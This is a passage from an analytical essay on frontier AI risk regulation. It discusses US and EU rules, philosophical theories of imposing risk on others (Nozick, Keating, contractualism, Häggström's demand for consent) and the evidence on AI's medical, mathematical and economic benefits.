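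Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing to changes with legislators, and signed the amended version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) shows that the amended version no longer requires harm to be a "probable consequence", which brings it closer to Feinberg's rule. But the amendments also removed the ban on unreasonable risk and cut the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million.

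New York's amended act (2026) does add a rule that a large developer may not operate a frontier model in the state without filing a statement of who owns the company and whom officials can contact. Like Mill's register of poison sales, this places very little burden on an honest developer. Another bill, in the New York State Senate, would move back towards the original act by directing officials to set minimum standards against "unreasonable levels of catastrophic risk".

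### What Europe and the developers count as acceptable

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is stricter as written than either state's law. It is a voluntary way for developers to comply with the EU's AI Act. The experts who led the drafting of its safety chapter expected the Act's rules on systemic risk to apply to only 5 to 15 companies. A developer that signs the Code must estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk, but may use a label such as "moderate" instead of a number. It may proceed with developing, selling or using the model only if it judges the risk acceptable after leaving a safety margin for mistakes such as overrating its own safeguards.

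The developer chooses the criteria for "acceptable" and has to justify them to the EU's AI Office. The passages on acceptance never mention benefits. Benefits appear in a recital, which encourages methods that reduce biosecurity risks "without unduly reducing beneficial biomedical capabilities". Whether the risk is necessary matters here too. If a developer can block help with weapons and keep the help with medicine, the medical benefits don't justify allowing the help with weapons.

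It is hard to see how any risk could be acceptable without reference to what people get in return. There is some case for leaving benefits out of the acceptance test, since developers profit from their models and will tend to overrate them, while an outside evaluator can at least test what a model can do. But drug regulators require manufacturers to prove benefits in trials, which is why they can approve chemotherapy that would be intolerable as a treatment for headaches.

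Some developers say that they weigh benefits. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) lists the safety frameworks of five companies, including Meta and OpenAI. In the first version of its framework, published in February 2025, Meta said that considering benefits and risks together would let it preserve the benefits of the technology while keeping risk at "an appropriate level". The framework covered catastrophic cyberattacks and chemical or biological weapons. Meta said it would stop developing a model that would uniquely enable such an attack, and would not release one that gave an attacker significant help, unless it could reduce the risk. It did not attach numerical probabilities to these thresholds.

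OpenAI's framework of April 2025 defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, a much higher threshold than the 50 casualties in SB 53. OpenAI also reserved the right to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided that this didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. This is similar to discounting benefits that people could have had anyway, since a developer adds little danger if the same danger already exists. But if every company reasons this way, one careless release could lower the standard for all of them.

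Companies know their models best, so their estimates deserve attention. But a company shouldn't have the final say on whether its product is worth the risk to strangers, any more than drivers should set their own speed limits.

### Why lighter restraints need less justification

The state can require a company to publish its reasoning on much weaker evidence than it would need to shut the company down. The reason lies in *c*, the value of the benefits and liberty lost through restraint. A lighter restraint costs less, so a smaller expected harm can justify it. But it usually prevents less as well. If a restraint removes a fraction *e* of the risk, it is worth having when

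*e* × *p* × *g* > *c*

If banning the model would remove the whole risk of the same $20 billion harm but cost $1 billion a year in lost benefits and liberty, the ban would be worth it only when the yearly chance of the harm is above 1 in 20. Compulsory testing that halves the risk and costs $50 million a year would be worth it when the chance is above 1 in 200. A duty to publish risk assessments might remove only a tenth of the risk, but if it costs $2 million a year, it would be worth it when the chance is above 1 in 1,000.

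The American statutes roughly follow this pattern. SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act would have blocked a release only if the risk was unreasonable. SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act apply to risks that are merely foreseeable and material, but require only publication, reporting and some paperwork. Legislators could therefore support the later laws without agreeing on how likely a catastrophe is or what frontier AI is worth.

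Disclosure also produces evidence. If officials don't know whether the chance of harm is 1 in 100 or 1 in 10,000, incident reports and test results may help them find out, and they can then tighten or repeal the rules. A mistaken ban is harder to correct because people don't see the benefits they have lost.

A restraint does no good if it is too light to change anything. SB 53's full duties apply to companies with annual revenues above $500 million, so its maximum penalty for a violation is less than 0.2 per cent of such a company's annual revenue. A company could treat the penalty as a fee. If *e* is zero, even a rule that imposes little burden fails the test, and it may do harm by giving people what Newsom called "a false sense of security".

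A good case for a light restraint doesn't count against a heavier one, either. At a yearly chance of harm of 1 in 100, the testing in this example prevents $100 million of expected harm for $50 million, while a ban would prevent $200 million for $1 billion, so the state should require the tests and allow the model. If the tests then showed that the chance was really 1 in 5, or 1 in 10 with testing, the remaining expected harm would be $2 billion a year. That exceeds the $1 billion cost of a ban, so the state should ban the model.

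## When those who bear the risk are not those who benefit

The Hand formula and the test for bans both compare everyone's total losses with everyone's total gains. The result is the same whether the people who gain are the ones in danger or strangers to them. Many critics of such balancing regard this as its basic mistake.

A patient who undergoes a painful operation gets better health in return, but when a company endangers its neighbours to serve its customers, the neighbours get nothing, however much the customers gain. Rawls argued that utilitarianism, the view that the best policy is the one that produces the most total well-being, overlooks this difference. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971) he wrote that it "does not take seriously the distinction between persons", because it treats a choice between different people's interests as if one person were choosing among their own. Philosophers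 call this distinction the *separateness of persons*. Feinberg was not a utilitarian, but his rules are open to the same objection, since they let an activity's value to some people count in favour of endangering others.

### A factory and its neighbours

Suppose a factory is the only producer of a drug that saves 100 lives a year in a country of 10 million people. Its fumes give each of the 10,000 people who live nearby a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying each year, so they kill one neighbour a year on average. Sealing the plant would remove the danger. It would cost the company $30 million a year, and the company would still make a profit. If a life is worth $10 million, a little less than American regulators now assume, sealing the plant costs three times the value of the life it saves. On the multiplication reading, the factory should stay open and unsealed.

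The neighbours have a good reply about the seal. Spread over the whole country, $30 million is $3 per person per year, and nobody paying that would have nearly as serious a complaint as a neighbour who has to breathe the fumes. The neighbours have a much weaker case for closing the factory if it can't be made safe, because the 100 patients who would die are separate people too.

### Rights against being put at risk

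Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) describes rights as boundaries around people that others may not cross without permission. Killing a neighbour clearly crosses a boundary, but a theory of rights sets no probability threshold, so it doesn't settle whether a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing a neighbour also crosses one. Nozick considered three policies for risky acts. The state could ban the act and punish it even when nobody gets hurt, allow it if the person compensates anyone who does get hurt, or allow it only if the person compensates everyone exposed to the risk.

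Banning every risk would stop traffic and most industry. Paying everyone exposed to a risk seems fairest, but measuring and pricing all the risks that people impose on each other would be enormously expensive. Paying only the injured is much simpler, but the factory's victims die and can't be paid. Nozick suggests that if the company had to pay $10 million to a victim's estate, each neighbour could sell the right to that payment in advance to a firm that buys thousands of such rights. With a 1 in 10,000 chance of a payout each year, the right would sell for at most $1,000 a year, which the neighbour could spend while alive. Nozick admits that the person who dies still doesn't get full compensation.

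Money may not be enough even for injuries that heal. Nozick imagines telling someone that you may break their arm next month and will pay them $2,000 if you do. They would spend the month jumping at noises, and if you never did it, they would get nothing for the worry. He thinks this kind of fear is a reason to ban some acts even if the victims would get full compensation.

If the state bans a risky act, it may owe compensation to the person it stops. Nozick thinks that people who protect themselves by forbidding an epileptic to drive should make up for the disadvantage, since almost everyone drives and life without a car is hard. But he sees no reason for a factory's neighbours to compensate an owner who has to give up a dangerous process and has other ways to make a living.

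It is hardest to draw a line between permitted and forbidden risks when rights can never be outweighed. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, points out that if such rights forbid any chance of killing someone, they forbid almost every action, and if they forbid only acts that are certain to kill, they almost never apply. A threshold in between gives odd results. If nobody may expose a neighbour to more than a 1 in 8,000 chance of death a year, a company could open either of two factories in the same town, each with a 1 in 10,000 risk, but not both, even if each would save 100 lives.

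McCarthy (1997), in *Rights, Explanation, and Risks*, avoids the problem by giving up the idea that rights are absolute. He thinks everyone has a right not to have others impose any risk of harm on them, however small, but that others may infringe this right when the good they would do sufficiently outweighs the burden. He compares this to a person who will die without a drug and takes a little from an owner who is away on holiday. The person may take the drug but owes the owner compensation, and may not take it if the owner needs it to survive.

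McCarthy also gives an example of why tiny risks matter. Smith wants to get rid of a noxious chemical cheaply. If he dumps it in a pond, one neighbour will face a 1 in 100,000 chance of death. If he pours it into a river, a million people will each face a 1 in a million chance. A rule that protected people only from "high" risks might forbid using the pond but allow using the river, even though using the river would kill one person on average. McCarthy tentatively concludes that the rights of many people combine into a stronger reason against the act.

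That brings his theory close to the balance that the objection targeted. The remaining difference is the word "sufficiently". He suggests that the good probably has to be much greater than the burden, and perhaps that at least one person must gain more than the person at risk loses. The drug passes this test because it saves a patient's life while exposing a neighbour to a 1 in 10,000 chance of death. Leaving the plant unsealed to save everybody $3 fails. Leaving it unsealed would pass, however, if a single owner kept the whole $30 million, so the condition needs some further limit on which gains count.

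### Fair shares of danger

The neighbours could also complain that they get a bad deal. Fletcher's paradigm of reciprocity, based on how much danger each side poses to the other, gives this complaint some support. Fletcher uses it to explain the English case of *Rylands v. Fletcher* (1868). Water from a new reservoir had flooded a neighbour's coal mine, and the courts made the reservoir's owner pay. The mine posed no comparable danger to the reservoir. Fletcher argues that the case would have come out differently if both sides had owned reservoirs.

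The factory's neighbours may drive cars and keep dogs, but they don't poison the company's air. Reciprocity therefore supports making the company pay. But reciprocity is a rule about compensation, so it doesn't settle whether the company must seal the plant.

Keating (2003), in *Irreparable Injury and Extraordinary Precaution*, explains why paying compensation afterwards isn't enough when people die. American tort law compensates relatives for a wrongful death, but it has never made the wrongdoer pay for the most important part of the loss, which is what the life was worth to the person who lost it. The law therefore puts too little pressure on people to prevent irreparable injuries.

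Keating defends two stricter standards found in American statutes. The *safety* standard requires people to eliminate every significant risk of devastating injury, whatever the cost. The Food Quality Protection Act of 1996 allows pesticide residue on food only if there is "a reasonable certainty that no harm will result". The *feasibility* standard requires people to reduce such risks as far as they can without crippling the activity. Federal law applies it to workplace hazards such as cotton dust, which had given an estimated 35,000 textile workers the most disabling form of brown lung disease. Under the feasibility standard, the company has to seal its plant, because it can pay the $30 million and stay in business.

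Keating's argument rests on fairness instead of individual rights. Death and disability take away abilities that people need for almost any life they might choose, while few benefits add as much. It is unfair for a few people to suffer such losses so that everyone else can have something slightly cheaper. This is persuasive about the $3 but less so if the plant cannot be sealed. The safety standard would then close the factory and leave 100 patients to die for the sake of one neighbour. In *Principles of risk imposition and the priority of avoiding harm*, Keating writes that only some gains are important enough to justify a significant risk of devastating injury, and calls this a judgment of "comparable value". Saving lives surely qualifies, so the factory could run under that test.

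### The case for cost-benefit analysis

Defenders of cost-benefit analysis think the stricter standards waste lives. Suppose barriers along dangerous roads would save one driver for every $5 million spent. The $30 million for the seal could then save six drivers instead of one neighbour. The drivers are separate people too, and it isn't obvious how to justify the extra deaths to them.

Defenders of cost-benefit analysis also argue that no other test gives workable answers. *Is Cost-Benefit Analysis the Only Game in Town?* (Keating 2018) takes its title from the legal scholar Barbara Fried, who thinks nothing else can currently set standards for useful but risky conduct. Words like "significant" and "feasible" do leave a lot open. In a 1980 case about benzene, the lead opinion in the US Supreme Court suggested that a 1 in 1,000 chance of death could well be significant and a 1 in a billion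 chance could not, which leaves a millionfold range undecided. Feasibility also depends on profits, so a struggling company may leave its neighbours in more danger than a rich one. Sunstein adds that very strict standards can lead to too little regulation, because an official whose only option is a ruinously strict rule may prefer not to regulate a chemical at all.

Keating replies that the stricter standards are already in use, so they can't be unworkable. Cost-benefit analysis looks more precise because it assumes that everything, including a life, can be exchanged at some price, and its critics reject that assumption. If the company doesn't seal the plant, the $30 million will probably go to its shareholders, not to road barriers. The six drivers matter a great deal when a government is dividing up a fixed safety budget, but they don't give a private company a reason to keep the money.

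### Whether better prospects for everyone are enough

*Contractualism*, which the American philosopher T. M. Scanlon developed, is the moral theory that takes the separateness of persons most literally. It holds that an act is wrong if every principle permitting it is one that somebody could reasonably reject. Contractualists compare people's objections one at a time and never add them together, so no number of $3 savings could outweigh a death. But it is unclear whether a neighbour's objection to the fumes is to dying or only to a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying.

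Aaron James and Johann Frick judge risks *ex ante*, by people's prospects before anyone knows the outcome. Frick's *Contractualism and social risk* (2015) is the best-known defence of this view. The view works well for vaccines. If a disease would kill 1 child in 100 and a vaccine kills 1 in 100,000, every child has a better chance of surviving with the vaccine. No parent could reasonably object to the vaccine in advance, even though everyone knows it will kill some children.

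The factory is different, because its neighbours bear a risk that other people don't. The drug saves 100 of the country's 10 million people a year, so it raises the average resident's chance of surviving the year by 1 in 100,000. The fumes lower each neighbour's chance by 1 in 10,000, which is ten times as much. If the fumes lowered it by only 1 in a million, the neighbours would gain overall and would have no complaint.

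When people's prospects conflict, the ex ante view favours whoever has the strongest individual claim. If nobody knows who will need the drug, a neighbour of the factory has the strongest claim, so the factory must close, even though closing it will save one person and let 100 others die. If doctors have already identified this year's 100 patients, each patient has a far stronger claim than any neighbour, because each will die without the drug, so the factory stays open. It is hard to believe that whether the factory may stay open should depend on whether the doctors have made their diagnoses.

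The obvious objection is that the fumes will almost certainly kill several neighbours over ten years, and it may not console them that they once had good prospects. *On Ex Ante Contractualism* argues that contractualists should judge risks *ex post*, by what happens to people. A neighbour's death then counts as fully as a patient's, and because the two claims are equally strong, one can decide by the number of lives at stake on each side. But the ex post view makes it hard to justify ordinary conveniences such as air travel, which kills somebody sooner or later, because no passenger's holiday is as important as a life.

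*Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* proposes, as a compromise, discounting people's complaints by the objective risk they face rather than by the risk as far as anyone knows. Suppose the fumes kill only people with a rare gene, which one neighbour in 10,000 carries. Each neighbour's risk of death is then 1 in 10,000 only as far as anyone knows. The carrier is in fact very likely to die, and so has a very strong complaint even if nobody can identify them.

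*Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that the ex ante view also can't explain why victims of risky practices should be compensated. In advance, a neighbour might be just as happy with $1,000 a year as with a promise that, if the fumes kill them, their family will receive $10 million. But once somebody has died, it seems wrong to tell the family that they will get nothing more because everyone was already paid $1,000 a year.

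### Extinction and people without a vote

The risk of extinction from AI falls on everyone, including people with no vote in the countries where developers work. A farmer in Malawi can't vote against an American senator who opposes AI regulation, and probably owns no shares in an AI company. New medicines might eventually reach the farmer, but that could take years. Effective treatment for HIV arrived in rich countries in 1996, and a decade later most Africans who needed it still weren't getting it.

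The risk of extinction from AI is not reciprocal in Fletcher's sense, even though AI executives would die too. Reciprocity requires people to impose risks on each other, and the farmer does nothing that could kill the head of an AI company. Fletcher would excuse people who could not have known that they were creating a risk, but that excuse isn't available here. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement, quoted in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), that called for making "the risk of extinction from AI" a global priority.

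Nozick's policy of paying the injured can't work for extinction, since nobody would be left to pay or be paid. The developers could try to pay everyone in advance. Even if the chance of extinction were only 1 in 2,000, they would owe each person $5,000 if a life is valued at $10 million. For 8 billion people that comes to $40 trillion, about a third of what the world produces in a year. Using a lower figure for poor countries would reduce the total, but only by treating the lives of people there as worth less. A developer could offer cures instead of cash, and that might be a fair exchange if the cures reached the people who had borne the risk.

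On the ex ante view, one person's gain can outweigh a risk to 8 billion others. Suppose a project has a 1 in 100 chance of causing extinction and a 1 in 5 chance of giving a dying patient ten more years. The patient gains two years on average, while a healthy child with 70 years ahead loses 0.7 of a year. The patient therefore has the strongest claim, even if no one else stands to gain. This is a surprising result for a theory meant to stop many small gains from outweighing one grave loss. Contractualists can avoid it by allowing numbers to count in extreme cases, as many people already think they should. On these figures, the project would kill 80 million separate people in expectation.

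Keating's idea of comparable value gives a more sensible test for AI. A cure for cancer might justify some risk to people's lives, but faster office work would not, even if it were worth more money. His feasibility standard would also require developers to take every safety measure they could without giving up the work, not only those that pass the Hand formula.

### Häggström's demand for consent

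In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) argues that the developers also need permission. He imagines sitting in a taxi with two members of his family when a drawbridge starts to open. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but has a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would say no. Häggström, writing just before OpenAI released GPT-5, compares the driver to the company's chief executive, Sam Altman. He concedes that GPT-5 could do far more good than saving five minutes. But he argues that it might also endanger 8 billion people instead of four, that nobody can reliably estimate the probability, and that Altman, unlike the driver, has not asked the people he might endanger.

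The absence of a catastrophe from GPT-5 doesn't prove that releasing it was wise, just as a safe landing doesn't prove that a car jump was wise. Häggström also warns that small risks add up over a series of releases. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson had said that he would accept a 2 per cent chance of extinction from continued AI development. If developers took that risk with each new model, humanity's chance of surviving 35 releases would be about 49 per cent (0.98<sup>35</sup>), and someone who consents to the risk of one release hasn't consented to the combined risk of all 35.

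Doctors need each patient's informed consent to such risks. Häggström accepts that this rule doesn't extend to projects that affect everybody, because giving each person a veto would amount to a ban. He asks instead for "democratically legitimate collective consent", given in elections where AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. In his 2026 essay *Full speed ahead!*, he says that consent from "a solid majority of the world's population" is a reasonable minimum.

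He is right to give up on unanimity. Among 8 billion people, someone will object to any project, and a rule that let any one person stop a project would have prevented most dams and power stations. The rule could even contradict itself when a project might prevent some deaths and cause others, because one person could veto going ahead while another vetoed stopping.

If 60 per cent of the world voted to accept a risk of extinction, the other 3.2 billion people would face it without having agreed. The maxim that whoever consents suffers no wrong can't apply to people who voted against the risk. Mill wrote *On Liberty* partly to warn against the tyranny of the majority. About a quarter of the world's population is under 15 and would have no vote, although children have the most years to lose.

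Democracies regularly impose risks on outvoted minorities, for example by building nuclear power stations. This seems legitimate when the losers had a fair say, the law protects their basic rights and they can try to reverse the decision later. Nobody can reverse extinction, so a simple majority looks too weak to approve a risk of it, and many constitutions require more than a simple majority for changes that are hard to undo. There is also no world electorate, so asking governments to agree by treaty would be more practical, though many of them don't answer to their own people.

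McCarthy thinks people who impose risks should normally seek consent first, but not when this would be unduly onerous, as it often is when they endanger a great many people. On his theory, though, the more people a project endangers, the more good it must do to be permissible without their consent. An AI developer whose project endangers all 8 billion people therefore cannot justify proceeding without their consent merely because asking them all would be too difficult.

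The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose calculation of the best time to build superintelligence often favours building it soon, compares building it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. As Häggström quotes him, 170,000 people die every day "of disease, aging, and other tragedies". Häggström complains that Bostrom says nothing about consent, but his most serious difficulty is that people also die without their consent when nobody builds the AI.

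However, the comparison with surgery supports Häggström more than Bostrom. A dying patient may accept a dangerous operation, but not on behalf of everyone else in the hospital. People who would rather face old age could complain about a developer who risks their lives, just as a victim's family could complain about the laboratory that let a virus escape.

The patients still have a complaint. If a state bans a project that would have cured them, it has stopped somebody from helping them, and they can fairly ask it to justify that. The force of their complaint depends on how many of them the project would have saved. Bostrom's figure comes to about 62 million deaths a year, but it includes deaths from every cause, and a year's delay would add only the deaths that AI would have prevented in that time.

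## What benefits frontier AI has delivered and what is still forecast

Nobody yet knows how many deaths AI could prevent. Some of AI's benefits have already reached patients, mathematicians and businesses. Others have appeared only in tests, such as correct diagnoses of simulated patients. The largest, including cures for most diseases, are still forecasts.

### Amodei's forecast

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made the best-known forecast in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He predicts that after "powerful AI" arrives, biology and medicine would make 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years. He defines powerful AI as a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can work alone for days or weeks, and can be run by its developer as millions of copies. As Asimov Press' *Levers for Biological Progress* reports, he imagines doctors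 preventing or treating nearly all infectious and inherited diseases and eliminating most cancers.

Amodei's argument starts from the tools that have driven much of modern biology, such as genome sequencing and gene editing. A small number of researchers invented them, with the same people often inventing more than one, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. If so, millions of highly skilled AI researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as fast. He accepts that cells and animals would still take time to grow, and he is very sceptical that a century of progress could fit into one year.

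His reasoning about lifespan is weaker. In a passage that AI for Less Suffering quotes, he notes that life expectancy rose from about 40 to about 75 in the 20th century, so doubling it again to 150 would be "on trend". But much of the earlier rise came from saving infants and children from infections. A child who survives measles may gain 70 years, while an 80-year-old who survives cancer usually dies of something else soon after. Demographers have estimated that eliminating cancer would add only about three years to American life expectancy. Reaching 150 would require medicine to slow ageing, which nobody has yet done in humans.

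Amodei's forecast covers the 5 to 10 years after powerful AI arrives, so cancer deaths today don't show that it has failed. In 2024 he thought powerful AI might come as early as 2026. Early in 2026, his essay *The Adolescence of Technology* said it could still be "as little as 1–2 years away", or considerably further. He cited an estimate that Anthropic's best model could do about four hours of human work with 50 per cent reliability. By December the leading models were often finishing software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. AI's abilities have grown about as fast as he expected, but nobody has shown that biologists are making major discoveries ten times as fast as before.

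### Benefits already in use

Frontier AI has so far contributed most clearly to mathematics. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The result implies that, for many optimisation problems, even slightly improving on the standard approximations is NP-hard, so there is almost certainly no fast way to do it. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, thought the proof's central construction was completely new.

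In November Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem that had been open since the late 1970s. *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, an analysis posted on LessWrong in December, counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved in the previous six months, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025.

These results show that AI can do original science, and mathematicians can build on them immediately. But mathematics suits AI unusually well because a computer can check a proof, whereas testing a cancer drug takes years of trials in patients.

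The gains in ordinary medical care are smaller. Korom and colleagues (2025) studied 39,849 visits to 15 clinics in Nairobi, where some clinicians used an assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-4o that warned them of likely mistakes. Physicians who reviewed a sample of the visits found 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the assistant. The study did not find that these clinicians' patients recovered significantly better.

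In a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women, Hernström and colleagues (2025) found that radiologists detected 29 per cent more breast cancers and had 44 per cent fewer readings to do when an AI system helped to read the scans. The system was a specialised image reader, not a frontier model. Earlier detection probably saves some lives, but screening also finds cancers that would never have caused harm, and it will take years of follow-up to count the lives saved.

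The wider economic benefits are hard to see in official figures. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026), the economist Jason Furman estimated that building data centres had raised US GDP by about 0.3 per cent, or about 0.6 per cent with the accompanying stock market boom. These figures don't really measure AI's benefits, because GDP counts the construction of a data centre whether or not anyone benefits from its use. Furman calls the signs of productivity gains "debatable and not large".

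The economic benefits of frontier AI may take time to appear, just as factories took decades to reorganise around the electric motor. Some benefits may also go unmeasured, because GDP misses most of the value of free services, including medical advice from a chatbot. But a developer who claims large economic benefits today is relying mostly on a forecast.

### Results from tests

In October 2026 Microsoft researchers published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a system that diagnoses patients step by step. It simulates a panel of clinicians who decide what to ask, which tests to order and how to revise the diagnosis after each result (Reuters, *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor*, 2026). Earlier medical AI usually received all the symptoms and test results at once, so it did not have to do the difficult work of deciding what to look for.

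The researchers tested MAI-DxO on 304 very hard cases from *The New England Journal of Medicine*. It found the right diagnosis in 83 per cent of them, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). Physicians found it in 36 per cent when they could use textbooks and online references, and in 22 per cent when they couldn't. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80 per cent and the physicians 47 per cent.

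The hard cases exaggerate the advantage a hospital would see, because the physicians were generalists working alone, whereas a hospital would call in specialists for such difficult patients. The emergency cases are therefore more informative, and the gap of 33 percentage points in those cases is large. But neither set of cases shows that patients would live longer. A correct diagnosis doesn't help if the disease has no treatment, and a doctor can sometimes give the right treatment without knowing the exact cause. Microsoft plans to test the system with patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, but has not given a start date.

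Many drugs are proteins that work by binding to a particular target in the body. In November 2026 OpenAI reported that its general-purpose GPT-6 models could design new proteins by reasoning and writing code (OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*). The company Onava made 322 small proteins based on GPT-6.2's designs, and 35 of them, or 10.9 per cent, bound to their targets.

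A success rate of 11 per cent is useful because a laboratory can make hundreds of candidates and may need only a few good ones. But according to oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026), a Japanese news report, 18 of the 35 successes were for a single target and only one was for the hardest. GPT-6 also redesigned the binding loops of small antibody fragments, and 70 per cent of the 182 new versions bound to their target. Binding is an early step towards a drug, which must also avoid interfering with the body's other proteins, stay intact long enough to work and not poison the patient.

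Anthropic's main biological claim is more contested. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) says that the company's AI agents found the system "with only high-level direction from our scientists". CRISPR is a bacterial defence system that researchers turned into a tool for editing genes. Kanchwala's *Anthropic's Claude Discovers New Enzyme System* (2026) reports that about 950 agents analysed more than 200,000 sequences from viruses that infect bacteria, and that researchers then confirmed the finding in laboratory tests. Nobody yet knows what the enzymes do.

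*Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (Hunt, 2026) reports that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called the discovery "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. Mestre did not allege deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic has said that it did not train Claude on user transcripts and that its biology team can't see them.

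Even if Claude found the enzymes independently, the Copenhagen team seems to have found them first. Claude would then have confirmed the discovery and perhaps brought its publication forward, which is worth much less than a discovery nobody else would have made. The speed of the search, which took 21 hours, is better evidence of what AI might do for biology than the discovery itself.

### AI-designed drugs in trials

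As of 18 November 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had not approved any drug discovered or designed by AI, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*. Three candidates have reached at least Phase 3, the large trials that normally precede approval.

| Drug | Condition | Evidence so far | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zasocitinib | Plaque psoriasis | Clear or almost clear skin in 69–71% of patients, against 11–13% on placebo | FDA decision in early 2027 |
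| Rentosertib | Idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis | In a 12-week trial with 71 patients, those on the top dose gained 98.4 mL of lung capacity and those on placebo lost 20.3 mL | Phase 3 results around October 2029 |
| GB-0895 | Severe asthma | Two Phase 3 trials under way, each planned for 786 people | Results in late 2028 or early 2029 |

Zasocitinib is supported by the best evidence, but it has the weakest claim to being an AI discovery. Nimbus Therapeutics found it by using physics simulations and machine learning to assess more than 13,000 compounds aimed at a known target. Nimbus's head of research, Peter Tummino, says "first AI-approved drug" is "not the term I would use".

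Rentosertib is a better example, because AI chose the target as well as the molecule. It would also matter more to patients, since it is meant to treat idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, which scars the lungs and often kills within five years. But its trial was small, with 71 patients, and 12 weeks was too short to show whether the drug helps them live longer. Other AI drug candidates have failed, including one in Phase 1 and another in Phase 2.

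Jayatunga and colleagues (2024) made a first attempt to compare AI-discovered drugs with others. They found that 80 to 90 per cent of the AI-discovered drugs had passed Phase 1, which mainly tests safety, well above the usual rate. Only ten had completed Phase 2, the first serious test of whether a drug works, and about 40 per cent of those had passed, which is close to the historical average. If the pattern holds, AI has become good at designing safe molecules but not yet at predicting which ones will treat a disease.

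### From a discovery to a longer life

The original CRISPR took decades to reach patients. Japanese researchers noticed odd repeats in bacterial DNA in 1987, other scientists turned the system into a gene-editing tool in 2012, and regulators first approved a medicine based on it, Casgevy, in 2023. Casgevy treats sickle cell disease, but most people with the disease live in sub-Saharan Africa and cannot get it, because it costs $2.2 million in the United States and requires chemotherapy and a long hospital stay.

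AI might have shortened the first 25 years considerably, but it has less effect on the later steps. Developing a drug typically takes 10 to 15 years, and about one candidate in ten succeeds, according to prg-sh. Phase 1 lasts several months, Phase 2 up to two years and Phase 3 between one and four. According to FDA figures cited by AIAIAI.FYI, about 70 per cent of drugs pass Phase 1, 33 per cent pass Phase 2 and 25 to 30 per cent pass Phase 3. Multiplied together, these rates imply that only 6 or 7 in every 100 drugs that enter human trials pass all three phases.

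Suppose a drug would take 12 years to develop, including 5 before the first human trial. If AI cut those 5 years to 1 and changed nothing else, the drug would still take 8 years. AI could do more good by predicting which drugs will fail. If it doubled the Phase 2 pass rate to 66 per cent, twice as many drugs would pass Phase 2 from the same number of trials, even if each trial took just as long.

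Amodei thinks drugs that work very well could take about a year from start to finish, because a large effect shows up quickly in a trial and regulators have faster routes for urgent treatments. His best example is the COVID-19 vaccines. Moderna settled on its vaccine's design within days of seeing the virus's genome in January 2020, and American regulators authorised it that December.

The example shows that trials can be fast, but a better designer would have saved little time, because testing and production took almost the whole year. Governments sped up production by paying for factories before they knew whether the vaccines worked, and the trials were quick because the virus spread so fast that enough volunteers caught it within months. A trial of a drug for a slow disease can't go as fast. Rentosertib's Phase 3 trial treats each patient for a year, but it will take about three years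 to produce its main results. It is recruiting about 320 patients at 47 centres, or about seven per centre. AI might find suitable patients sooner by searching medical records, but it can't shorten the year of treatment.

Drugs against ageing would take even longer to test. A trial that waited to see whether healthy 60-year-olds lived longer would last decades. Researchers could instead measure something in the blood that changes with age, but they would first have to show that people live longer when a drug changes it. Amodei hopes AI will build simulations or laboratory models good enough to replace some human testing. If it did, his timetable would look much more plausible, but no regulator yet accepts a simulation in place of a large trial of a new kind of drug.

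Even after a drug is approved, manufacturers have to make enough of it. The FDA listed semaglutide, the active ingredient in the weight-loss drug Wegovy, as in shortage from 2022 until early 2025, although it was very profitable and its maker was building factories as fast as it could. Patients also need a doctor to prescribe the drug and somebody to pay for it. AI could expand access to medical advice sooner than it could expand drug manufacturing, since an app that gives sound advice costs very little to copy. AI may therefore save lives sooner through diagnosis than through drug discovery, especially where there are few doctors.

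### Which benefits need frontier systems

Some of these benefits don't require ever more capable general systems, so they give little reason to think the risks of building such systems are necessary. Supporters of *tool AI* want developers to build systems that help people with particular tasks but don't act on goals of their own.

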